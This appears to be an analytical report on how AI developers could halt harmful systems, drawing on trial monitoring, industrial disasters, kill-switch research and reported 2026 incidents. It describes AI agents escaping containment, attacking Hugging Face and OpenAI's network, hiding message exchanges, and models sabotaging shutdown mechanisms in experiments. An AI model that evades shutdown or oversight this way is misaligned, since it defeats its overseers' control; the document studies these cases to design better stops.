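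A board needs some protection against mistaking chance for harm. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, written for a trial of a way to ventilate damaged lungs, sets a threshold for harm in advance. The board would review the results after 172 and 344 deaths, and would consider the evidence of harm strong enough if chance alone would produce such a difference between the groups less than once in 100 times. Torcetrapib would just have met that standard. If the drug had made no difference, each of the 133 deaths would have been about equally likely to fall in either group, and a split as uneven as 82 to 51 would occur slightly less than once in 100 times.

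Frequent checks of a trial's data make a false signal more likely, as *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* warns. That trial's plan also holds that a board should need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In an African trial of rapid fluid treatment for critically ill children, the fluid seemed to help at first. Mortality within 48 hours was 13.5 per cent among children who did not get the treatment and around 10 per cent among those who did. As more children joined, mortality without the treatment fell to 7.0 per cent, while mortality with it stayed around 10 per cent, according to *When enough is enough*. The board eventually stopped the treatment, which was routine in many rich countries.

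AI developers already do part of such a trial when they give a new version to some users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The groups would have to be much bigger to reveal a rare harm. Suppose 0.07 per cent of users normally have a crisis in a given week and a new version raises that share by a tenth. With 100,000 users in each group, the developer would expect 70 crises in one and 77 in the other, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. With 10 million in each, it would expect 7,000 and 7,700, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

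ChatGPT has enough users for this kind of comparison, but OpenAI gave everyone the April 2025 update within two days, which left no comparison group. With a slower rollout, an independent board could have compared users who had the update with users who did not, using a threshold agreed before anyone saw the results. Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the board monitoring the torcetrapib trial could only recommend a stop, but it was independent of Pfizer, the drug's developer.

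### A running total

Once everyone has the new version, a developer can compare its figures only with earlier ones. An alarm set for any very bad week may miss a slow rise. A better method carries small excesses forward from week to week. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

Let *x*(*t*) be the number of harmful cases that staff confirm in week *t*, and let *k* be a weekly allowance set slightly above the normal number. Each week, staff add the new cases to the running total *S* and subtract the allowance. If the result is negative, they reset it to zero:

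*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*).

They halt when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*. Without the reset, a long run of good weeks could offset a later rise and hide it.

In an invented example, a developer normally confirms about 10 cases a week in which its chatbot encouraged someone to give up necessary medical treatment. From week 5, after some minor updates, the true rate rises to 12 a week. The developer has set *k* at 11 and *h* at 10.

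| Week | Cases, *x* | *x* − 11 | Running total, *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 10 | −1 | 4 |
| 9 | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| 11 | 9 | −2 | 7 |
| 12 | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| 13 | 14 | 3 | 12 |

In week 13 the total rises from 9 to 12, which is over the limit, so a halt is due. That week had 14 cases, fewer than week 9, and a manager who looked at it alone would have seen no reason to stop.

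Suppose the developer had instead set an alarm at 20 cases in any one week. If cases are independent and the true rate is 12 a week, each week has about a 2.1 per cent chance of reaching 20. The alarm would therefore take about 47 weeks on average to go off, whereas the running total would detect the rise in about 9.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the running total would also give more false alarms. At the normal rate of 10, it would trigger a false halt roughly once every 60 weeks, compared with once every 290 weeks for the alarm at 20. If the developer raised *h* to 18, false alarms would fall to roughly one every 300 weeks, and the running total would still detect the rise in about 17 weeks on average. At two extra cases a week, that means 34 extra cases before the halt instead of 94.

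Any employee who can see the weekly counts can easily calculate whether a halt is due, but choosing what to count is harder. CTV News put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in late February 2026, and the reported figure reached 1.2 billion in December. Growth of a third would push many counts over the limit even if the model had not changed, so *k* has to rise with the number of users. An allowance of 11 in February would have had to be almost 15 by December. A more sensitive detector could also set off a false alarm, so staff would need to run the old and new detectors side by side for a while.

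Management could also defeat the rule without breaking it, by recalculating the normal rate every few months from recent figures. A slow rise would then raise the normal rate too, and *S* would keep returning to zero. The developer should therefore fix the normal rate in advance and have someone outside the product team approve any change.

Even if the baseline is set honestly, the rule detects only a worsening. With *k* at 11, the developer would accept 10 cases a week indefinitely, or 520 a year. Whether that is tolerable is a separate decision. A fixed yearly limit might be needed, like the limits on a radiation worker's dose, and the developer would have to stop on reaching it even if the rate had never risen.

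A halt under this rule need not shut down the whole service. The developer could restore the last version from before the rise, as OpenAI did in April 2025, or stop the chatbot from discussing medical treatment until staff found the cause.

### When nobody agrees what to count

Some slow changes are too broad for a stop-work right to address. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose control over their future without any AI system rebelling or suddenly seizing power. On this account, economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, and those that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't. The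 changes would also reinforce one another. For example, companies that make money with few employees could spend it lobbying for laws that suit them.

Each step would be a sensible decision that no colleague ought to stop. A company might automate its accounts, and then a ministry might let a model draft its letters.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded on LessWrong that this outcome is implausible if developers can easily make each AI system do what its user intends. People with loyal and highly capable AI advisers could ask them how to protect their own interests, then act while they still had power. Kulveit and colleagues think that loyal systems would not be enough. An honest adviser might correctly tell a company that it must replace its staff or go bankrupt, and give every competitor the same advice. Greenblatt's argument is stronger if people would lose control because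 they failed to see what was happening than if they saw it but could not stop first without losing out to competitors.

A running total would not settle the matter, because the two sides would first have to agree what *x* is. They might use the share of national income that goes to wages, but a fall in that share could mean that people were losing their influence or living comfortably on their investments. Choosing *k* and *h* would mean deciding how much influence people may give up, which is a political question that the staff of one company have no special right to answer.

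A single developer could not enforce a limit on how far wages fall. If it stopped selling its models because wages had fallen too far, its customers could buy from another developer, and wages would probably keep falling.

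## Stopping activity that runs in many places at once

A single developer cannot stop wages from falling, but it ought to be able to stop its own AI agents from breaking into another company's computers. That danger is immediate and visible. In a trench or beside a live electrical cabinet, whoever notices the danger is close enough to shout or reach for a switch. But when an AI agent attacks someone's servers, that person may see only strange activity, while the agent runs alongside hundreds of others in a data centre on another continent.

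Some industries faced this problem long before AI. On a railway or a network of oil platforms, the person who sees the danger may need to stop a machine that is miles away and under someone else's control.

### Platforms that kept pumping

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform that sent its oil ashore through the same pipeline as two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper. An operator in the control room pressed the emergency shutdown button, but it controlled only Piper's equipment. Claymore and Tartan kept pumping, and Claymore did not stop for about an hour.

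Claymore's manager knew that Piper was on fire but was reluctant to stop production and tried to consult managers ashore. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the continued pumping had probably fed the fire, because pressure in the shared pipeline pushed oil back towards Piper. He found the managers of Claymore and Tartan ill-prepared for an emergency on a connected platform. About 20 minutes after the first explosion, a gas pipeline from Tartan burst. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

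An earlier stop might not have saved them. The gas pipelines already held so much gas under pressure that they could not have emptied in time, even with the supply shut off at the far end. But stopping earlier would have kept some oil from reaching the fire. The managers on Claymore and Tartan had the power to stop pumping, but they needed a rule telling them to do so at the first report of a serious fire on Piper, without asking anyone ashore.

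### Signals along the line

Railways had rules like this in the nineteenth century. When a train breaks down, the next train is in danger too, because its driver may not see the obstruction in time to brake. Perez describes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required the guard of a stranded train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, fixing small explosive charges called detonators to the rail on the way. When the next train's wheels set them off, its driver had to stop and then go forward cautiously.

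The rules required a driver who heard a detonator and then saw no further signal to treat this as a danger signal. The railway also gave detonators to everyone likely to be near an obstruction, including the gatekeepers at level crossings. Later, crews could clip a wire across both rails, which made the signalling system register a train on that stretch of track. The signals behind it then turned to danger without anyone having to decide to change them.

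Passengers have less power. On modern British trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform so people can get off safely. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed onto the track from the ends of the carriages. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that the driver had received it.

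An AI developer could adopt the rule about missing signals by giving each agent access to tools and networks that expires after ten minutes unless a central system renews it. To halt 1,200 agents, staff would stop the renewals, and every agent would lose its access within ten minutes, including any that staff had lost track of. The computers and networks would have to enforce the expiry, because an agent could ignore a rule it was supposed to apply to itself. An agent that had found another way to get access would escape the halt.

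Under this arrangement, a fault in the central system would halt every agent unnecessarily. Permissions that last longer would let agents work through brief faults but would slow a deliberate halt. The developer might therefore use short permissions for hacking tests and longer ones for agents that only summarise documents.

### A stopped train that rolled away

Stopping a machine does not make it safe if nobody secures it afterwards. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. Perez recounts that the engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to stay pressurised.

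Later that night, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no locomotive running, the air pressure slowly leaked away. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll, and at about 1:15 it derailed in the town centre. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The firefighters were right to stop a dangerous machine, but it was holding a more dangerous one in place. The Canadian government responded with rules on securing parked trains. Railways had to keep unauthorised people out of the cabs of unattended locomotives and remove the handle that sets the direction of travel. The rules also banned leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

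An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose agents run on many servers, and one of those servers also runs the filter that blocks their access to the internet. An engineer who sees something suspicious on that server and switches it off might remove the filter while agents on the other servers keep running. Those agents could then reach the internet if the network routes traffic around a filter that is down, but they would be cut off if their only connection ran through the filter.

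Chemical engineers usually choose the first kind of design, arranging valves so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state. On the train at Nantes, by contrast, a loss of power slowly released the brakes.

### What an AI halt has to reach

Machinery standards distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and cutting it after a controlled stop. An AI developer would need both kinds of stop. Staff can usually cut off a training run immediately, but if an agent is halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, an abrupt stop could leave some records in neither.

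The table suggests what staff would have to do for each kind of activity.

| Activity | How to stop it | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Stop the chips, after saving a copy if there is time | Weights in secure storage, with no copy of the model running |
| Test run | Cut its network connections, then stop the model and keep the logs | No connection to outside systems, and the evidence intact |
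| Internal agents | Finish or undo the current step, then cancel their passwords and digital keys | No access, no scheduled jobs and no half-finished changes |
| Hosted service | Refuse new requests and offer an older model | Nobody can use the suspect model, and customers who depend on it have a substitute |
| Tasks already sent to outside systems | Cancel them where possible and warn the recipients | Every task cancelled, or checked and reported to the recipient |

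One halt may have to cover several kinds of activity. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model may use software tools and send messages while it trains. Stopping the chips ends the training, but a program that the model started on another computer may keep running.

Tasks that have already left the developer's systems are the hardest to deal with. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, which staff must close one by one. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem in March 2019, when the US government grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. The order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. An AI developer might likewise let a harmless payment go through because interrupting it would cause more trouble. But it could not recall an email containing stolen data,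 so it would have to tell the people affected.

Staff need a complete record of what the agents have sent and to whom. It must be stored where the agents cannot alter it and must survive the halt. An engineer who erases a compromised server to stop an attack may also erase the only list of victims.

The consequences of a mistaken halt also vary between the rows. A junior engineer who wrongly stops a test run loses the company some time and computing, but wrongly withdrawing a hosted model that a hospital uses to schedule operations may harm patients. A developer could reasonably let anyone stop a training run or an internal test but require a second person to agree before withdrawing a public service, provided that the second person is always on call.

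### Narrow and broad stops

Even a developer with a good procedure may not control everything it needs to stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that people can interrupt an AI system at many levels, from chips to software and networks, and that different organisations may control each one. At each level, the stop can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or many connections, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Whoever orders a stop therefore has to find out where the activity is coming from, how to end it with the least disruption, who can do that and how to check that it has worked.

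A broad stop may still fail if it is made at the wrong level. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six successive steps. The system's developer or operator first has to detect the problem. It can then disconnect the system from the network and cancel its passwords, or shut down the model itself. If that fails, the data centre's operator can close the facility. The last two steps are forced disconnection from the internet and then from the electricity grid.

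Cutting the electricity might not stop the activity, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. Finding the right building could be difficult too, because running a model takes far less computing than training it, so more sites can do it and many of them are small. A developer's staff can act directly only on the first three steps, and the third fails if copies are already running on computers the developer does not control.

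A hosted model may also run in several data centres at once. Stan (2026) explains in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that companies design these systems so that when one part fails, others take over its work. This is useful during a power cut, but it means a halt has to reach every site, and the developer may not own all of them.

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone because it could not single out the foreign nationals whom the US government had ordered it to exclude. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure had access to Mythos, and they lost it too.

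The government had acted because someone had shown a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. By 26 June the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had a filter against the method.

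The withdrawal was quick, but it was much broader than the order required. Staff with a halt right could face the same choice. If their only switch turns off a service for every customer, they may wait for stronger evidence than they would need to turn off one risky feature. A developer that wants people to stop early should build narrow switches in advance, such as one that cuts off a model's internet access but leaves the rest of the service running.

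### When the victim notices first

A halt cannot begin until somebody connects the harm to the system causing it. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, making that connection took longer than detecting the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs. On 20 July, staff connected the activity to the attack. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part the next day.

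Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems, but the agents kept running. From 13 to 19 July they also attacked OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a group of research computers there. Only OpenAI could stop the test runs, and it did not yet know that it needed to.

OpenAI had interrupted the agents once before without realising it. In early July, after a crash, its security team rebuilt a system that the agents had been using to exchange messages, which erased the messages. The company then resumed its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. Another team had noticed some of the message exchange in May, but the people leading the repair did not know about it. They stopped only the activity that was causing the crash, so the agents were able to start again.

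A gatekeeper in 1898 could stop an approaching train without knowing whose it was, but Hugging Face had no equivalent signal to send to an unknown developer. Developers could make their agents identify themselves to the systems they use, though an agent that was breaking the rules might conceal its identity. A standing rule could also require developers running hacking tests to check their own logs whenever a company reports an unexplained intrusion. Companies report intrusions so often that halting every test on each report would be excessive, but a quick check on 16 July might have saved OpenAI several days.

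Smaller incidents can go unnoticed for much longer. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm, but for those two months nobody at Anthropic could have told the police to ignore it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

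Giving more employees the power to halt work would not have shortened these delays much, because the employees did not know that anything was wrong. The people who might have known worked for the police, the Australian government or Hugging Face. For effects outside the company, a developer needs a way for outsiders to report suspicious activity to someone who can search the logs and stop the agents. It also needs to search the logs without waiting for a report, since the recipient of a false tip may take it for spam.

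### An alert that did not stop the run

The incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 was much easier to detect. An agent in a training run reached the internet when it should have had no access. Stan reports that the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have shut down automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. TechSpot counts the two and a half hours from the acknowledgement instead.

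On either count, roughly nine-tenths of the time between the first contact and the stop came after a person had acknowledged the alert. The agent had access for about 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the automatic shutdown had worked at once, it would have had access for about 12 minutes. If the 30-minute limit that OpenAI set in August for proving an alarm false covered this alert, and staff had followed it, the figure would have been about 42 minutes.

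This was the kind of danger that stop-work authority assumes. It was immediate, instruments detected it, and someone with a duty to respond knew about it within about 15 minutes. The run was also on computers that OpenAI could stop. The industrial model therefore fits this case well, and the weak point was the shutdown, which failed when it was needed. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company paused training of its most advanced models, but it announced that pause days later, which could not make up for the failed shutdown.

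Automatic shutdown can slow people down if they trust it too much. An employee who expects a run to stop by itself may acknowledge the alert and start investigating the cause. The system should therefore send one report when somebody has seen the alert and another when the run has stopped. If the second report does not arrive within a few minutes, it should page someone who can stop the run by hand, and keep paging until the run ends.

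The shutdown system also has to be independent of whatever it is supposed to stop. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI developer has to allow for the agent itself, which might interfere with the shutdown system. After agents took control of research computers at OpenAI in July, staff could not safely have relied on those computers to stop the agents.

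Asking the agent to stop is even less reliable. Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when the researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and a separate test with more realistic ones found a rate of about 16 per cent, but either rate is far too high for an emergency stop. Staff can avoid the problem by acting on the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. If they remove that software's password or network connection, the model's requests to send messages will have no effect.

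Other agents obey too easily. In another case that Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to match an agent's owner's and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Anyone at a building site can shout "stop", and a false alarm delays work by a few minutes. An AI developer can let any employee order a halt, but its systems have to verify that the order comes from an employee, and the order should remove the agent's access without giving it to anyone else.

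Testing is the only way to find out whether all this works. In September 2026, according to Stan, California's governor told officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models and to test it regularly. Developers could run their own drills without waiting for the state. They could start a harmless training run, trigger an alert without warning the staff on duty, and disable the automatic shutdown so that somebody has to stop the run by hand. They would time this, then search for programs still running, passwords that still worked and messages still waiting to go out. If the drill took two and a half hours, the company would learn that before it had to stop an agent.

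## Halting after model weights have been copied

A shutdown drill covers only the computers that a developer controls. Stopping a crane ends the danger because there is only one crane, but a copy of a model's weights will still run elsewhere even if the developer switches off its machines and erases its own files.

Whoever holds the weights can also alter the model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that users of an open-weight model can remove its safety controls and retrain it for particular tasks. Retraining can change a model a great deal. The Chinese developer Z.ai built GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026 from the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training and reports that scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled. Most people who download a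 model lack Z.ai's skills and computers. Even so, the copies may eventually be able to do more than a test on the day of release shows.

### Publishing the weights

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

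At first, only trusted partners could use the model, so Z.ai could still have cancelled the release. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, as Cornelißen reported in *GLM-5.3* (2026). After that, Z.ai could take down its own page, stop issuing updates or cancel the next version, but none of this would affect copies on other people's computers.

Z.ai's safeguards included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to make it reject malicious tasks. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. The training is built into the weights, but further training can weaken or remove it. The delay therefore probably did more to help the partners, who could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had the model, than to make the copies safe.

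### Theft

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose them to a thief. A halt can work during the copying, because the files are large and an incomplete copy is of little use. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, which gives staff more time to notice a theft.

Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and data can leave at no more than 100 megabits per second. Copying everything would take about 22 hours. If an alert came after 12 minutes, as in OpenAI's September incident, the thief would have less than 1 per cent of the files. Even if staff took another two and a half hours to cut the connection, the thief would have about 12 per cent. A thief might instead take small amounts over several weeks, so staff would also need to keep a running total of how much data leaves.

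Police may be able to seize a stolen copy of a model's weights if one group keeps it to itself, but if the thief posts it online, anyone can download it, as with an open release. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers only. Within about a week, somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

### Training on a model's answers

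A model's abilities can also spread without its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies estimated that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

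The developer of the strong model can end the extraction at once by blocking the accounts responsible, but the rival keeps what its own model has already learned. Unlike half of a stolen weights file, half of the answers it wanted may be useful to the rival. A late halt still helps because it denies the rival the remaining answers.

The accounts are hard to find because any one question may look like ordinary use. The agencies recommended watching for suspicious patterns, sharing information between companies and making extraction more expensive, according to a summary by the security firm OffSeq. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Tom Uren doubted that an earlier US government plan against distillation would worry China's AI developers.

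Releasing even a hosted model is only partly reversible, because its developer can withdraw the model at any time but not the abilities that others have distilled from it. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If the researchers are right, some of the abilities of those two hosted models are now in a model that nobody can withdraw.

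### What industry does when it is too late to stop

On Saturday 10 July 1976, a reactor at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. Staff had stopped the batch for the weekend more than six hours earlier, but the material left in the reactor kept heating up. After the release, there was nothing left to stop, and the authorities turned to limiting the harm. They closed off the contaminated land, evacuated more than 700 people, starting only about two weeks after the release, and slaughtered animals to keep dioxin out of food. Later, they removed and buried the soil.

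Asbestos is a slower example. Britain banned the last common type in 1999, but the ban did not remove the asbestos already in its buildings. Whoever is responsible for a workplace must find out whether it contains asbestos, keep a record of where it is and tell anyone who might disturb it. Material in good condition often stays where it is, because removing it can release fibres.

A manufacturer can sometimes recall a dangerous product. In the United States, carmakers recalled about 67 million Takata airbags because some could explode and spray metal at people in the car. The recall took many years, even though carmakers could trace many owners through vehicle registration records and few owners wanted to keep the airbags.

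| Response | What it relies on | Equivalent for copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A list of owners, most of whom want the repair | Ask known partners to delete their copies; this fails with anonymous downloaders and thieves |
| Containment | A danger that stays in a known place | Have websites remove the files and data centres refuse to run them; private copies remain |
| Warning | People who can protect themselves | Tell those at risk which attacks the model makes easier |
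| Clean-up | A way to remove the danger or make it harmless | Repair the software flaws that the model could exploit |

A recall is the weakest option for weights because the people most likely to misuse a copy are the least likely to give it up, and one surviving copy can replace all the others. The asbestos approach is more promising because it protects people from the material without having to remove it. However, news of a dangerous model may lead attackers to look for it, whereas builders usually try not to disturb asbestos once they know it is behind a wall.

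Clean-up can work better for software than for asbestos. Once everyone has installed the repair for a flaw, no copy of the model can use that flaw, wherever it runs. But the repair has to reach users quickly, because publishing it too early can help attackers before it protects anyone. *Open-weight models*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

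Biology has no equivalent of a software update that protects everyone within days. If a copied model could help someone make a pathogen, governments might instead tighten checks on companies that make DNA to order. This would make the model's advice harder to use without changing the model itself.

### Orders to delete a model

Agencies can require a company to destroy a model, and the US Federal Trade Commission has done so several times. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built from its users' photos. Its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to delete facial images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same.

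Both cases concerned the misuse of personal data, not what the models might be able to do. Disputes over data also do not always force a developer to delete a model. In a 2025 settlement with authors, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy its files of pirated books, but it did not have to delete any models.

A deletion order works if the company holds every copy or knows who does. Rite Aid could contact its suppliers, but Z.ai cannot contact everyone who has GLM-5.3, and no single court has power over them all. After publication, an order against the developer alone could do harm, because the people who understood the model best would lose the copy they needed to study it and help defenders, while outsiders would keep theirs.

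Laws written for AI add little. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

### What waiting is worth

Because a developer can do so little after publishing weights, it should treat publishing them differently from opening a hosted service. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher argued that waiting has a value of its own when the decision is whether to build on wild land, which nobody can restore afterwards. That same year, the French economist Claude Henry showed that someone who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too readily. Neither argument requires the decision-maker to be unusually afraid of risk.

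In an invented example, releasing a model now is worth 10, and releasing it after further tests is worth 8. The model has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm worth 150, and the tests would show whether it will.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 − 0.05 × 150 | 2.5 |
| Wait, and publish only if the model is safe | 0.95 × 8 | 7.6 |
| Release now in a form that can be withdrawn, limiting the harm to 15 | 10 − 0.05 × 15 | 9.25 |

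Waiting has three times the expected value of publishing the weights now, but a manager who looked only at publishing might approve it because its expected value is positive. If the developer can withdraw the model and limit the harm to 15, releasing it now is the best of the three options. The model, the chance of harm and the loss from delay are the same in each case, so the difference comes only from whether the developer can undo the release.

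In the example, a delay is justified when the chance of harm exceeds about 1.4 per cent if the weights cannot be recalled, or about 29 per cent if the model can be withdrawn. A single threshold for both kinds of release would therefore be too high for published weights or too low for a hosted service.

Real tests can miss a danger. If the tests in the example would catch only half of dangerous models, waiting would be worth about 4.1, still more than the 2.5 from publishing immediately. Publishing immediately would be the better choice only if the tests would catch fewer than about 28 per cent of dangerous models. Waiting without learning anything is worse than publishing immediately, because the developer takes the same risk for a smaller benefit.

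A developer can use a hosted release as part of its tests. It gets most of the benefit, watches how people use the model and decides later whether to publish the weights. This works best for dangers that show up in ordinary use. A few months without incident are little evidence about the risk of a rare biological attack, and the developer may not notice attempts at distillation in time.

A voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of certain closed models for cyber risk but does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The framework therefore leaves out the releases that are hardest to undo.

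### If rivals are only months behind

A developer might delay releasing its weights at great expense, only for a rival to publish an equally dangerous model soon afterwards. The halt would then have delayed the danger only until the rival's release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

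Open models may lag further behind closed ones in the abilities that would justify a halt. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap in cyber abilities at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

| Estimate | Date | Ability measured | Gap |
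|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Summer 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The estimates also depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be closer to what a copy could do in practice. The gap has also not been closing steadily. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's four-month estimate was slightly larger than the one it made in October 2025.

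In the invented example, this objection succeeds if a rival is likely enough to publish an equally dangerous model. Suppose a rival will certainly do so, and the expected harm of 7.5 will occur whoever publishes first. The value of waiting then falls from 7.6 to 0.1, so publishing now, at 2.5, is better. Waiting is still better if the chance that a rival will publish is below 68 per cent.

Waiting can also be worthwhile when the rival is certain to publish, if defenders use the time. In the example, they would have to prevent about a third of the harm during the delay. Six months might be enough to do that for software flaws, but probably not for an unfamiliar pathogen. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI similarly warns that a shorter gap between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare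 for new kinds of attack.

A halt can also lengthen the time rivals need to catch up. Withholding a model from the public denies them its weights and also the answers they would need to distil it. If every developer publishes because it expects the others to, that expectation may come true only because they all acted on it. An employee who calls for a halt should therefore ask which rival is close, how the company knows and what defenders could do in the meantime.

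### The case for open weights

Some people argue that publishing weights makes the world safer. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to The Next Web, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. GLM-5.3 could also give companies a cheaper way to find hidden weaknesses in their own systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article. Outside researchers can examine the inner workings of an open-weight model in ways that hosted services rarely allow.

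Defenders can also benefit because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that they have downloaded. The organisations that lost access to Claude Mythos 5 in June could have kept using such a model.

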